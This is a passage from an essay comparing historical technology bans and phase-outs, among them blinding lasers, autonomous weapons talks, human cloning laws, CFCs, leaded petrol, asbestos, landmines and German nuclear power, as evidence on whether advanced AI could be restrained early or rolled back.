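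Both devices that had alarmed delegates seem to have disappeared. Doswald-Beck reports "indications" that Norinco had taken its laser off the market. The American case is better documented. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser five weeks after ordering it, although the treaty may not have required it to. Army lawyers had argued in 1994 that even a ban on blinding weapons would not affect the laser, since its main purpose was to disrupt optical equipment. Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry had worded the new policy to protect the laser.

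An Army memorandum of November 1995 claimed that the treaty forbade only mass blinding and allowed soldiers to blind individuals. Perry rejected this reading in May 1996. He acknowledged that the treaty did not ban production, but wrote that the Pentagon had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using".

By 2015, 104 states had joined the ban, according to Watts. Iran, Syria, North Korea and South Korea were among those that had not, yet Crootof wrote that year that no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. The ban may have created a stigma that influenced non-members too, as Human Rights Watch suggests, but low demand would also explain why they did not use the weapon.

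### Landmines at the same conference

Most delegates had come to Vienna to talk about landmines. The chairman of the committee on lasers wanted to finish quickly and set aside four half-days for the subject. Those sessions produced a treaty, while the talks on mines broke down. States had to meet twice more in Geneva in 1996 before they agreed on tighter rules for mines. (In 1997 many of them went further and banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty.)

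Comparing blinding lasers with mines is a better test of timing than most historical comparisons, because largely the same governments discussed both weapons in the same city, during the same three weeks and under the same convention. Armies all over the world had stocks of mines, while hardly any had a blinding laser. Mines were also much better known to the public, and campaigners won support for the laser ban from the European Parliament and the Organization of African Unity by adding it to resolutions about mines.

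The result fits premise 2, but the two weapons differed in other ways. New rules on mines would affect weapons that armies already owned and planned to use. The laser ban let every army keep its rangefinders and target designators, and the only purchase it is known to have threatened was the American order for fifty rifle-mounted lasers.

Armies had presumably acquired so many mines because they found them useful, while the United States had not fielded laser weapons partly because its soldiers saw little use for them. Usefulness could explain both why armies had mines but no lasers and why governments gave up lasers more readily. If so, the lack of lasers in service mostly reflected how little armies wanted them, and it need not have caused the ban's success.

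Watts tried to separate such factors by comparing efforts to regulate weapons ranging from medieval crossbows to nuclear bombs. He finds that weapons not yet in service have been "somewhat tolerant" of regulation. Weapons in wide service have resisted bans for long periods but are "by no means prohibition proof". Watts calls the link between non-deployment and successful regulation "tenuous", partly because states are unlikely to deploy a weapon that obviously breaks the laws of war. He thinks effectiveness may matter most, since states have rarely given up a weapon that works very well.

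### Early bans that failed

Weapons that states banned early and that later proved useful, or at least seemed useful, help separate the effect of a ban's timing from that of the weapon's usefulness. Doswald-Beck describes Protocol IV as the first ban on an unused weapon since 1868. That overlooks two declarations that states adopted at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference, perhaps because both failed.

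One declaration prohibited dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons "and other methods of similar nature" for five years. The first aeroplane did not fly until 1903, so the declaration came before the technology that would make bombing from the air effective. States renewed it in 1907, but several of the original parties, including France, Germany, Japan and Russia, did not ratify the renewal. The declaration is technically still in force, but it did not significantly restrict bombing in any later war. Watts attributes this failure to the ability of aircraft to reach enemies that armies on the ground could not.

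The other declaration, the ban on asphyxiating gas, covered only gas released by projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres in 1915, German troops released chlorine from canisters, which Lamberth and Scharre conclude was technically allowed. They add that nobody had known before the war how useful gas would be, and that Germany tried it in the hope of a decisive advantage. The ban's early date was a disadvantage because the drafters guessed wrongly about how armies would deliver the gas, and because governments had promised not to use a weapon without knowing how useful it might be to them.

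States banned the use of gas again in 1925, after armies had used it on a large scale. Britain, France and the Soviet Union reserved the right to answer a gas attack in kind, and some states have broken the rule since. But Watts notes that gas had not proved to be a war-winning weapon, and Lamberth and Scharre describe its later use as occasional and confined to "pariah states". The 1925 ban has therefore held better than the earlier one, which states adopted before gas was widely used.

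An early ban can also rest on a fear that later looks misplaced. The 1899 conference also banned expanding bullets in war, yet police forces now use them widely because they are less likely to pass through one person and hit another. A commentator in Just Security raises a similar objection to Protocol IV, that advances in treating blindness may weaken the ICRC's argument that blinded soldiers could never recover. This does not seem a strong reason to allow blinding lasers, since a possible future treatment is little help to someone already blinded. But it does show that a ban on a particular technology depends on assumptions that advances in science can make outdated.

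Lamberth and Scharre consider several early bans successful, including those on biological weapons, on nuclear weapons on the seabed or in space, and on military bases in Antarctica or on the moon. Many of these bans required governments to give up little. For example, a state that keeps nuclear missiles on land and in submarines can do without more of them on the ocean floor.

Lamberth and Scharre say it "may be easier, in some cases" to ban weapons that armies do not yet rely on for defence. But they put more emphasis on how a weapon's military value compares with how horrible people think it is, and on whether states can agree on a clear rule and check that others are keeping it. These factors would explain why most states have renounced chemical weapons while the nuclear powers keep far more destructive ones.

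These cases support only a weak version of premise 2. Blinding lasers were probably easier to ban because they were not yet in use, so there were no stocks to destroy and no army had to replace a weapon it relied on. But early bans on useful weapons failed, and a late ban on gas did comparatively well. How much governments want a technology seems to matter more than how soon they try to ban it. That is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to restrain AI, but for a different reason than the usual reply gives.

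### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The laser ban was tested further as a model for banning "killer robots". *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) reports that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013 and that states met to discuss a ban in May 2014. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, remarks on how fast this was. The idea went from a campaigners' report to a meeting of more than eighty states in little over a year. By contrast, Sweden and the ICRC waited eight years, from 1986 to 1994, for governments to hold a separate session on lasers while preparing for the review conference.

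In its 2015 memo, Human Rights Watch compared autonomous weapons with blinding lasers. It said that both offended the public conscience, could harm civilians, and were likely to spread to terrorists and repressive governments, and that in both cases it was unclear whether existing law was sufficient. It also said the laser treaty had shown that states could ban a weapon without losing legitimate uses of the same technology. Human Rights Watch asked governments to agree in December 2016 to negotiate a ban, and to finish within a year or two.

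Crootof replied that autonomous weapons and blinding lasers had little in common. Only one of the twelve conditions for a successful ban, the involvement of campaign groups, favoured banning autonomous weapons. The rest were irrelevant, inconclusive or unfavourable. Autonomous weapons can react faster than people and operate where people would die, so armies have no obvious substitute for them. Crootof thought they were much more like crossbows and submarines, which earlier authorities had tried and failed to ban, than like blinding lasers.

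Human Rights Watch had already accepted that lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but it argued that this made banning them more urgent. Crootof complained that the memo never considered how the difference would affect governments' willingness to agree. Human Rights Watch was mainly explaining why the world needed a ban, while Crootof was estimating whether states would accept one. A weapon that needs banning can also be so useful that governments refuse to ban it, and the same may be true of advanced AI.

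The memo contains one argument that could persuade a government to give up a useful weapon, and it is not among Crootof's twelve conditions. Experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting had predicted that rich countries would have blinding lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch says this prediction helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the lasers than if everybody did. Lamberth and Scharre likewise think states comply with arms control mainly because they fear others will respond in kind. The argument should also apply to cheap autonomous drones, but it works only if governments expect their rivals to comply.

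Human Rights Watch's timetable proved far too optimistic. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that by November 2026, when the parties to the convention held another review conference, armies were using autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere. How many of them would count as "fully" autonomous is debatable. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged delegates to move towards a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

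More than 100 states wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties could block an agreement. After an all-night session on 20–21 November, delegates agreed only to start drafting an instrument, again by consensus. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Delegates have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding.

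The campaign against killer robots began before the weapons existed, as Human Rights Watch defines them. It had a better start than Sweden's campaign against lasers and far more governments behind it, but after thirteen years it has not won a ban. In *Killer robots*, Foulkes (2026) reports complaints from humanitarian groups that military AI is advancing much faster than diplomacy. A quicker negotiation might have achieved more before drones spread, but Crootof predicted in 2015 that the weapons' usefulness would make states resist a ban.

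In January 1995 the United States was almost the only state opposing a laser ban, and it could probably have prevented one. It changed its position after finding that its own officers had little use for the weapon. A similar change on autonomous weapons is harder to imagine while armies are using them in several wars. The states that want a binding treaty could instead write one outside the convention, as supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did. But Watts notes that the United States, Russia and China, which had invested most heavily in those weapons, have especially resisted the bans.

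## How early the human cloning bans came

Blinding lasers were close to production when states banned them, but human cloning was much further from use. Five countries had laws against it before Dolly the sheep was announced, and many more passed them when nobody could keep a cloned human embryo alive for even a week. Cloning is therefore a purer example of a preemptive ban than lasers, but it is harder to show that the bans are why no cloned child exists.

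### From Dolly to the United Nations

Dolly the sheep was born in Edinburgh in July 1996, and the news came out in February 1997. According to *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning*, an article on teaching law, President Clinton called human cloning "morally unacceptable", and Britain's fertility regulator soon announced that it would not license anyone to treat patients with the technique. Clinton also declared a moratorium on federal funding for human cloning research, but this did not apply to privately funded research.

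Some legislatures had acted years before the news about Dolly. *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) compared the rules in 30 countries and found laws against cloning in Spain from 1988, Germany from 1990, Sweden from 1991, Austria from 1992 and Iceland from May 1996. Denmark, Mexico and Peru legislated within months of the news, and Britain, Australia, Canada and others had followed by 2004. A few of the laws were temporary; Israel's ran for five years.

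Several of the oldest laws fitted the new technique badly. To make Dolly, scientists removed the nucleus from a sheep's egg and fused the egg with a cell from another sheep's body. No sperm was involved, so the egg was never fertilised. But Sweden's law regulated experiments on "fertilised ova", and Britain's 1990 Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation. The Pro-Life Alliance, a British group that opposed cloning, went to court to argue that the Act did not cover the Dolly technique. By the time Britain's highest court ruled that it did, Parliament had passed a separate ban. The drafters had made a mistake similar to that of the diplomats who banned gas only in projectiles in 1899, but a court or parliament can correct a national law much more easily than states can correct a treaty.

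The first binding international ban was a Council of Europe protocol, which opened for signature in January 1998 and came into force in March 2001. It prohibits any attempt to create a person genetically identical to another, living or dead, but it binds only states that ratify it. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 24 that have ratified it and nine that have only signed. Germany and Britain never signed, though both ban reproductive cloning in their own laws.

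France and Germany asked the United Nations in 2001 for a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning. Hardly anyone there defended it, and 63 science academies called for a universal ban, as Lorenzi reports in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*. The talks failed because governments disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists clone a human embryo to obtain stem cells and never place it in a womb. The United States wanted to ban both kinds, while Britain and others wanted the research to continue.

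After four years, the UN General Assembly settled for a declaration with no legal force. The *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) passed on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, so each government can decide what the prohibition covers. Britain voted against it because the text did not explicitly allow research cloning, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

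UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, then considered a treaty from 2008 to 2011. Its working group recommended one, withdrew the recommendation a year later and made it again before UNESCO dropped the matter (Langlois 2017, *The global governance of human cloning*). UNESCO's committees returned to the idea of a ban in 2015 but made no practical progress.

The dispute at the UN is useful evidence about timing because reproductive cloning and research cloning were at almost the same stage. No patient had received a treatment from research cloning, and the only report of stem cells from cloned human embryos, by a South Korean team in 2004, turned out to be fraudulent. Some governments still opposed banning research cloning because they expected it to be useful. If timing mattered most, the two kinds should have been about equally easy to ban. Governments also disagreed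 about the moral status of embryos, but that made a ban on research cloning more attractive to many of them.

### How many countries ban it

The best recent count comes from a survey by the International Federation of Fertility Societies (2019), which asked specialists about the rules in their own countries. In early 2018 they reported that reproductive cloning was not allowed in 59 of 72 countries and was allowed in two, and they did not know about the other 11. These figures are rough because a single person answered for most countries and the federation did not validate most of the answers. In reply to a later question, respondents from six countries said reproductive cloning was allowed with specific approval, which is hard to reconcile with a total of two. "Not allowed" may also refer to a professional guideline, so 59 is not a count of statutes.

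The United States still has no federal statute against human cloning, and state laws vary widely. Arizona and Arkansas ban all human cloning, while Alabama and Alaska have no law against any form of it, according to The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning*.

Six other countries in Pattinson and Caulfield's survey had no national statute in 2004: China, India, Ireland, Luxembourg, Portugal and Thailand. China nevertheless prohibited reproductive cloning by ministerial regulation, India had research guidelines against it, and Portugal had ratified the European protocol against it. The survey lists no rule for Luxembourg or Thailand. Pattinson and Caulfield found no country whose laws or guidelines permitted reproductive cloning, and they expected a government without a rule to make one quickly if anybody tried it.

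A country can stop a cloner even without a statute against cloning. Clonaid, a company founded by a religious group called the Raëlians, set up a laboratory in West Virginia to clone people. The US Food and Drug Administration shut the work down, and the Raëlians moved to the Bahamas.

### Cloned ponies and cloned embryos

The bans left related uses of cloning alone. Companies now clone dogs and livestock for paying customers, and the world's champion polo team has played on cloned ponies. Greely describes these markets as small, but the firms are still in business. Britain granted its first licence for research cloning in 2004, and eight of the 72 countries in the fertility federation's survey reported allowing it.

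When the bans passed, nobody was cloning people. No clinic offered it, no patients depended on it, and no industry stood to lose money from a ban. *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (Lin, 2026) states that no one has ever succeeded in cloning a person. Most of the cloning laws prohibited something that nobody would have to give up, as did the laser treaty, which let armies keep their rangefinders.

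### How much the technical obstacles explain

Scientists needed 277 attempts to produce Dolly the sheep, and primates proved harder. For years, human and monkey eggs given a new nucleus divided a few times and died before reaching the five or six days needed to yield stem cells. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs on the problem. The team obtained stem cells from cloned monkey embryos in 2007 and from cloned human embryos in 2013, after adding caffeine to the fluid in which the embryos grew.

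In January 2018 a Chinese team reported the first cloned monkeys. About 80 embryos led to six pregnancies and two live births. If human cloning succeeded at the same rate, a clinic would need around 40 cloned embryos for each child, and most of the pregnancies would fail.

Before 2013, when scientists showed that human embryos could be cloned, technical difficulty is enough to explain the absence of cloned children. It explains less after that. If difficulty were the main obstacle, we would expect more people to try as cloning became easier. Instead, the announcements came when cloning a person was impossible. Richard Seed, a physicist, promised to do it in 1998. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, said they had started pregnancies, and by 2004 Clonaid claimed 14 cloned children but would not let anyone test them. After the 2013 result, Greely could find nobody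 who even announced an intention to make a baby from a cloned embryo.

Interest in cloning humans may have faded because would-be cloners now know how hard it would be, which the early ones did not. Langlois notes that supporters and opponents of cloning mostly agree that attempting it now would be unethical because of the risks to mother and child. Those risks give reputable clinics a good reason to stay away. But they do not explain why publicity seekers lost interest too, since the risks were worse when those people were promising to clone humans.

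Greely calls this a mystery and suggests some partial explanations. In 2006 and 2007 scientists learned to turn ordinary skin cells into something like embryonic stem cells, which gave them a simpler way to get what they had wanted from cloned embryos. People who might once have dreamed of cloning may also have become more interested in editing an embryo's genes, which is also restricted. In both explanations, demand for cloning fell because researchers and parents found other things they wanted more.

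### The predictions in WIRED

Karpf went back through issues of the technology magazine WIRED from 1997 to 2002 and found repeated claims that human cloning was inevitable. In June 1997 Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, compared fear of clones to racism. In 1998 Seed wrote that if he did not clone a human, someone else would. The magazine predicted in a February 2001 cover story that someone would do it within 12 months. The president of Infigen, a company with a claim to a patent used in animal cloning, told the magazine that somebody had probably done it already because it was "too bloody easy". Infigen lost a patent dispute in 2003 and closed soon afterwards.

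The cover story gave a date for its prediction, so readers could see that it was wrong. Karpf thinks the predictions failed because they relied on a false picture of science, in which a lone genius breaks the rules and everyone else has to adapt. Research needs laboratories, equipment, years of funding and colleagues who check the results. Private investors will not pay for it while the science is so uncertain, so a government that withholds its money has a lot of influence. A university team that secretly cloned a child would also have to deceive its ethics board, and everyone on the team would risk being fired.

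This argument is persuasive about why cloning did not arrive on WIRED's schedule, but less persuasive as a complete explanation. The limits on federal funding did not stop Mitalipov's team from cloning human embryos in the United States, which brought the science to the point just before a pregnancy. He Jiankui also later broke the rules in much the way that Karpf considers unrealistic. In 2018 he revealed that two babies had been born from embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The threat of punishment evidently does not deter everyone, which makes it more striking that nobody is known to have taken the same risk to clone a person.

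### The contrast with in vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in a womb, met many of the same objections as human cloning. In the early 1970s the theologian Paul Ramsey and the bioethicist Leon Kass argued that it would be an unethical experiment on the future child. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the work of Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe. They carried on with private money, and in July 1978 Louise Brown became the first child born through IVF.

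The bioethicist Daniel Callahan remarked after Dolly that people had already discussed every argument about cloning in the 1970s, as The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* records. Lawmakers therefore avoided the usual difficulty of banning something before anyone understands its harms. Many of them objected to the act of copying a person, which they could judge before any child had been cloned.

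IVF has since become routine. Baker, Dyer and colleagues (2025) counted 3.3 million cycles of assisted reproduction in 83 countries in 2018. Its users and providers defend it. In 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine brought doctors and patients to brief Congress on protecting access to IVF, according to ASRM's *2025 wrapped advocacy and engagement in the office of public affairs*. Critics have won few restrictions. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, which opposes abortion, reviewed 16 countries and found that most gave embryos created through IVF very little legal protection.

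Supporters of cloning hoped to repeat this history. *Human Cloning Policies*, by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against reproductive cloning, warned that these supporters wanted to produce a child before a global ban was in place, expecting opposition to weaken afterwards. That is the best argument that timing matters. Once Louise Brown was born, opponents of IVF had to argue against a technique that had produced a healthy child and that other couples were asking for, which opponents of cloning have never had to do.

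But people wanted IVF before anyone had used it, because many couples could not conceive and IVF offered some of them their first chance to have a child of their own. Cloning came later and offered much less, because most people who might have considered it could already use IVF, with donated eggs or sperm if necessary. It would mainly appeal to people who wanted a copy of a particular person, such as parents who had lost a child. Greely doubts that this desire has gone away, but nothing suggests that it was ever common.

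Human cloning has also been harder to develop than IVF, though IVF was difficult and unproven in 1971 too. Edwards and Steptoe persisted without public money because so many patients would benefit if they succeeded. Demand for human cloning has been too low to give anyone a comparable reason to persist, which helps to explain why its technical problems remain.

The bans were easy to pass because they came early, when no patients or clinics were lobbying against them. Their timing does much less to explain why nobody has cloned a child since, because nobody has done so in places without a ban either. The laws may have had some influence beyond their borders, since most fertility specialists work in countries that would punish them or take away their licences. But low demand seems the best explanation, closely followed by technical difficulty, which seems enough by itself to explain the years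 before 2013. In terms of demand, AI resembles IVF more than cloning, and did so even before the first chatbot went on sale, because people could already see many uses for a machine that thinks.

An early ban on IVF would have been a better test of timing, because it would have had to withstand strong demand. The closest example is a late ban in Costa Rica, where few people had used IVF. The country's constitutional court stopped the treatment in 2000, after about five years in which doctors there had helped only a small number of couples have children. The ban lasted more than a decade. Couples who had lost their chance of treatment took the case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which ruled against Costa Rica in 2012, and by 2018 the country had two IVF clinics.

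## What happened when technologies in wide use were withdrawn

Costa Rica stopped IVF when only a few couples had used it. Other governments have withdrawn technologies that almost everybody used. In 1987 most households in rich countries owned a refrigerator that ran on CFCs, and within ten years those countries had almost stopped making the chemicals. Most of the world's cars once ran on leaded petrol, and no filling station now sells it for cars. These two withdrawals show that a ban can hold even after a technology is in wide use.

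People who think rollback has ample precedent can also point out that some withdrawn technologies were more established than AI is. CFCs and leaded petrol had been on sale for about half a century before governments moved against them, whereas ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Powerful companies fought both withdrawals. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the treaty on CFCs despite their rivalry, and every country has since joined it. Governments have also given up weapons they had paid for, destroying more than 55 million landmines. AI is a young product with only a few leading makers, so giving it up might look easier than much of what societies have already managed.

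How well the precedents support this view depends on details missing from a list of successes, such as whether a substitute existed, who paid for the change and whether it lasted.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Many industries relied on CFCs. DuPont sold them as Freon, which was cheap and, unlike some earlier refrigerants, not poisonous. Their use spread from refrigerators to aerosol sprays, foam and metal cleaning in the electronics industry (Maxwell 1997). In the United States alone, cooling equipment worth more than $100 billion relied on CFCs, according to Lieberman's *The High Cost of Cool*, a critical study for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

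In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. They estimated that losing a tenth of the ozone could cause 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Manufacturers questioned the science in full-page newspaper advertisements. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, but governments agreed on wider limits only after British scientists reported in 1985 that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring.

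The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required its members to hold CFC production at the 1986 level by 1989 and halve it by 1998, according to a summary by the Clinton White House. Developing countries that used little had ten extra years. Panels of experts periodically reviewed the science and the available substitutes, and governments relied on their findings to tighten the limits. Rich countries ended production for most purposes in 1996 and developing countries in 2010, with exemptions for uses that still had no good substitute, such as asthma inhalers. Members also stopped trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out could not profit by supplying members.

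Industry replaced CFCs largely with other chemicals that did the same job. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) assumed that substitutes would cost twice as much in some uses, and estimated that refitting or replacing 100,000 large chillers would cost $2.5 billion. Lieberman predicted that the phase-out would cost Americans between $44.5 billion and $99.4 billion over a decade, much of it for car air conditioning. Lieberman opposed the phase-out, but was right to expect that equipment owners would pay. DuPont could expect to sell the more expensive replacements. Maxwell accepts that the Montreal Protocol has lessons for other treaties, "but not those usually proposed".

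Rich countries cover part of poorer countries' costs through the treaty's Multilateral Fund, and they still argue about how much to pay. An expert panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 governments approved $695 million, EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports.

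The fund has work to do because old refrigerators and foam still contain CFCs, and the HFCs that replaced CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to cut HFCs as well. The UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. No government has reversed the ban on CFCs, but in 2018 scientists detected new emissions of one CFC and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell again.

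### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an American engineer who later helped to develop CFCs, discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Refiners all over the world began adding it to petrol. Peter Newman, who campaigned against leaded petrol, writes in the collection *Technologies in Decline* (Koretsky, Stegmaier and colleagues, 2023) that carmakers adapted by designing engine valves that used lead particles as a seal, while oil companies saved money by refining petrol to a lower standard. By about 1980, leaded petrol released some 280,000 tonnes of lead a year, compared with about 2,000 tonnes from natural sources.

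Scientists had known since the 1920s that the lead in petrol was dangerous. In the 1970s they linked high levels of lead in children to lower IQ and disordered behaviour. But much of the early pressure for unleaded petrol came from the catalytic converter, which carmakers fitted to reduce smog. Lead ruins converters, so cars with them needed unleaded petrol.

Substitutes for leaded petrol were cheap. Refiners could produce better petrol without lead, and owners of older cars could fit stronger valves. By 1996 the World Bank saw "no excuse" for leaded fuel in any city. The main obstacle to withdrawing it was the companies that profited from it. Octel, which made the lead additive, told drivers that unleaded petrol was suitable only for cars with catalytic converters, and paid for research that made the evidence against lead look less certain. Its successor, Innospec, admitted in 2010 to bribing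 officials in Iraq and Indonesia.

Refiners and drivers paid for the switch to unleaded petrol, but Newman makes clear that the delay did far more harm by damaging children's brains. The United States first required filling stations to offer unleaded petrol in the 1970s, and Japan became the first country to complete the switch in 1986. Australia took until 2002, and Algeria sold the last leaded petrol for cars in July 2021. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel, and the dust beside old roads still contains lead. Leaded petrol has not returned to filling stations, although MTBE, one of the additives that replaced lead, proved harmful enough that several American states banned it too.

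### Asbestos in the United States

The United States banned asbestos only after most of its use had already ended. In 1973 the country used about 800,000 tonnes of asbestos in products such as insulation, roofing and brakes. That year a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, upheld an insulation worker's claim against manufacturers, and many more lawsuits followed. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule to end almost all remaining uses in stages. Industry sued, and in 1991 the same court struck down most of the rule. The judges said the EPA had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to reduce the risk, and had not properly considered whether substitutes, for example in brakes, might also be dangerous.

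The court struck down the ban on asbestos products in use, but left in place the part of the rule that stopped companies from introducing new uses of asbestos or reviving old ones they had already abandoned. This is some of the best evidence for premise 2, because the same judges made both decisions about the same substance under the same law.

Asbestos use collapsed anyway, to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s. Lawsuits had made it very expensive, and manufacturers had found a different substitute for almost every use. Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported. Those uses included diaphragms for making chlorine, gaskets in chemical plants and some brakes, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Chlorine makers can use asbestos-free membranes instead,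 and the rule gives them five to twelve years to switch.

Even this small remainder was hard to remove. In June 2025, under President Trump, the EPA asked to pause the litigation while it reconsidered the rule (Bloomberg Tax, *EPA Seeks Changes in Asbestos Rule Affecting Chlorine Makers*, 2025). It later dropped the plan (Washington Examiner, *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal*). Industry lawyers argued that the ban went too far, while unions and health groups said it did not go far enough (Borst, *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*, 2026). By May 2026 the affected companies were already complying with one of the disputed requirements, so the chemical industry withdrew its claim over it (Bloomberg Law, *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit*, 2026).

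On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the asbestos ban because none of the challengers had shown it had the right to sue (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*). *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) notes that this is the first asbestos ban under the federal law on toxic substances to survive an appeal. But the judges did not consider whether the ban was lawful. Two months earlier, the same court had struck down an EPA rule on the solvent methylene chloride (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*), so a challenger with a better claim to sue might still succeed against the asbestos ban.

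Asbestos has damaged workers' health, and manufacturers and their insurers have paid large sums through the courts. The 2024 rule does not cover the asbestos already in old buildings, which will remain a danger for decades.

Governments in Canada supported asbestos mining in Quebec until 2012, even though only two towns, with about 31,000 people between them, had relied on it since the 1980s (McDowall, 2022, *The political economy of actively phasing out harmful industries*). The miners had a special place in Quebec's history because of a strike in 1949, and national politicians were wary of offending the province. Mining ended almost immediately after the subsidies stopped.

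### Anti-personnel mines

In the 1990s most armies owned anti-personnel mines, which cost little and slow attacking infantry. The mines also kill civilians long after a war ends, and a campaign about those deaths led to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. Its supporters negotiated it separately after talks under the UN convention on conventional weapons failed in 1995. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, although many have needed more time to clear them.

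Armies had only partial substitutes for the antipersonnel mines that the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits. The treaty allows anti-vehicle mines and explosives that a soldier sets off by remote control, and rich countries could also rely on artillery and aircraft. These alternatives need more money or more soldiers than a mine that stays in the ground for years. Governments paid to destroy their own stocks, and foreign donors have paid for much of the clearance in poorer countries. More than 160 states joined the treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not, and they still have millions of mines. Land in dozens of countries remains contaminated.

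The treaty's record was better before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia has used mines there on a large scale, and five of its neighbours have since left the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. The treaty does not let a country leave while it is at war, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its membership, which the treaty does not provide for.

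Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining the mine ban treaty in 2012, even though it might need them. It could do so while the risk of invasion seemed small. When that risk grew, the alternatives to mines no longer seemed good enough. A government might likewise give up military AI when war seems unlikely and want it back when the risk grows, especially if its rival had never signed the ban.

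### Nuclear power in Germany

Germany shut down working nuclear plants, whereas the United States mostly stopped ordering new reactors and kept its old ones. Nuclear power supplied more than a fifth of Germany's electricity in 2010. Opposition had grown since the 1970s, particularly after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. In 2000, a government that included the Greens agreed with the utilities to phase nuclear power out. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in late 2010, but a few months later a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. The same government then closed eight reactors and gave the other nine until the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short extension during the gas shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

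Customers can use electricity from any source in the same way, although wind and solar plants do not supply it on demand. Germany built a great many of both, but it also burned coal that it could have avoided burning by keeping its nuclear reactors. Rogge and Johnstone, in *Exploring the role of phase-out policies for low-carbon energy transitions*, found that phase-out policies did far more than other measures to raise manufacturers' spending on new technologies. A phase-out can therefore help to produce a substitute for the technology it removes, which supports Drago's point about renewable energy.

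Customers paid for much of the new renewable capacity through a surcharge on their bills. The government paid the utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation, and the utilities paid about €24 billion into a public fund that took over the storage of their waste. Germany still has no permanent site for the most radioactive waste. Factories at Gronau and Lingen continue to process uranium for reactors abroad.

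Sweden and Belgium also decided to phase out nuclear power, but later reversed the decision. Swedes voted for a phase-out in 1980, and parliament set a deadline of 2010. By then only two of twelve reactors had closed, and parliament voted that year to allow new ones as replacements. Belgium passed a law in 2003 to close all seven of its reactors by 2025, and had shut three when parliament repealed the phase-out in May 2025. A distant deadline gives everyone time to adapt, but it also gives later governments time to cancel the plan, as Merkel's did for a few months.

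### The five cases compared

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Leaded petrol | Asbestos (US) | Anti-personnel mines | Nuclear power (Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How entrenched? | Over $100 billion of US cooling equipment | Most of the world's cars | 800,000 tonnes a year in 1973, very little by 2024 | In most armies' stocks | Over a fifth of electricity in 2010 |
| What prompted action? | A scientific warning, then the Antarctic ozone hole | Catalytic converters and evidence of harm to children | Disease and lawsuits | Civilian deaths and a campaign | Public opposition, Chernobyl, Fukushima |
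| Was there a substitute? | Yes, mostly other chemicals | Yes, better refining and other additives | Yes, a different one for each use | Partly | Yes, other sources of electricity |
| Who paid? | Owners of equipment; rich countries for poorer ones | Refiners and drivers | Manufacturers, insurers and sick workers | Governments and foreign donors | Customers, taxpayers and utilities |
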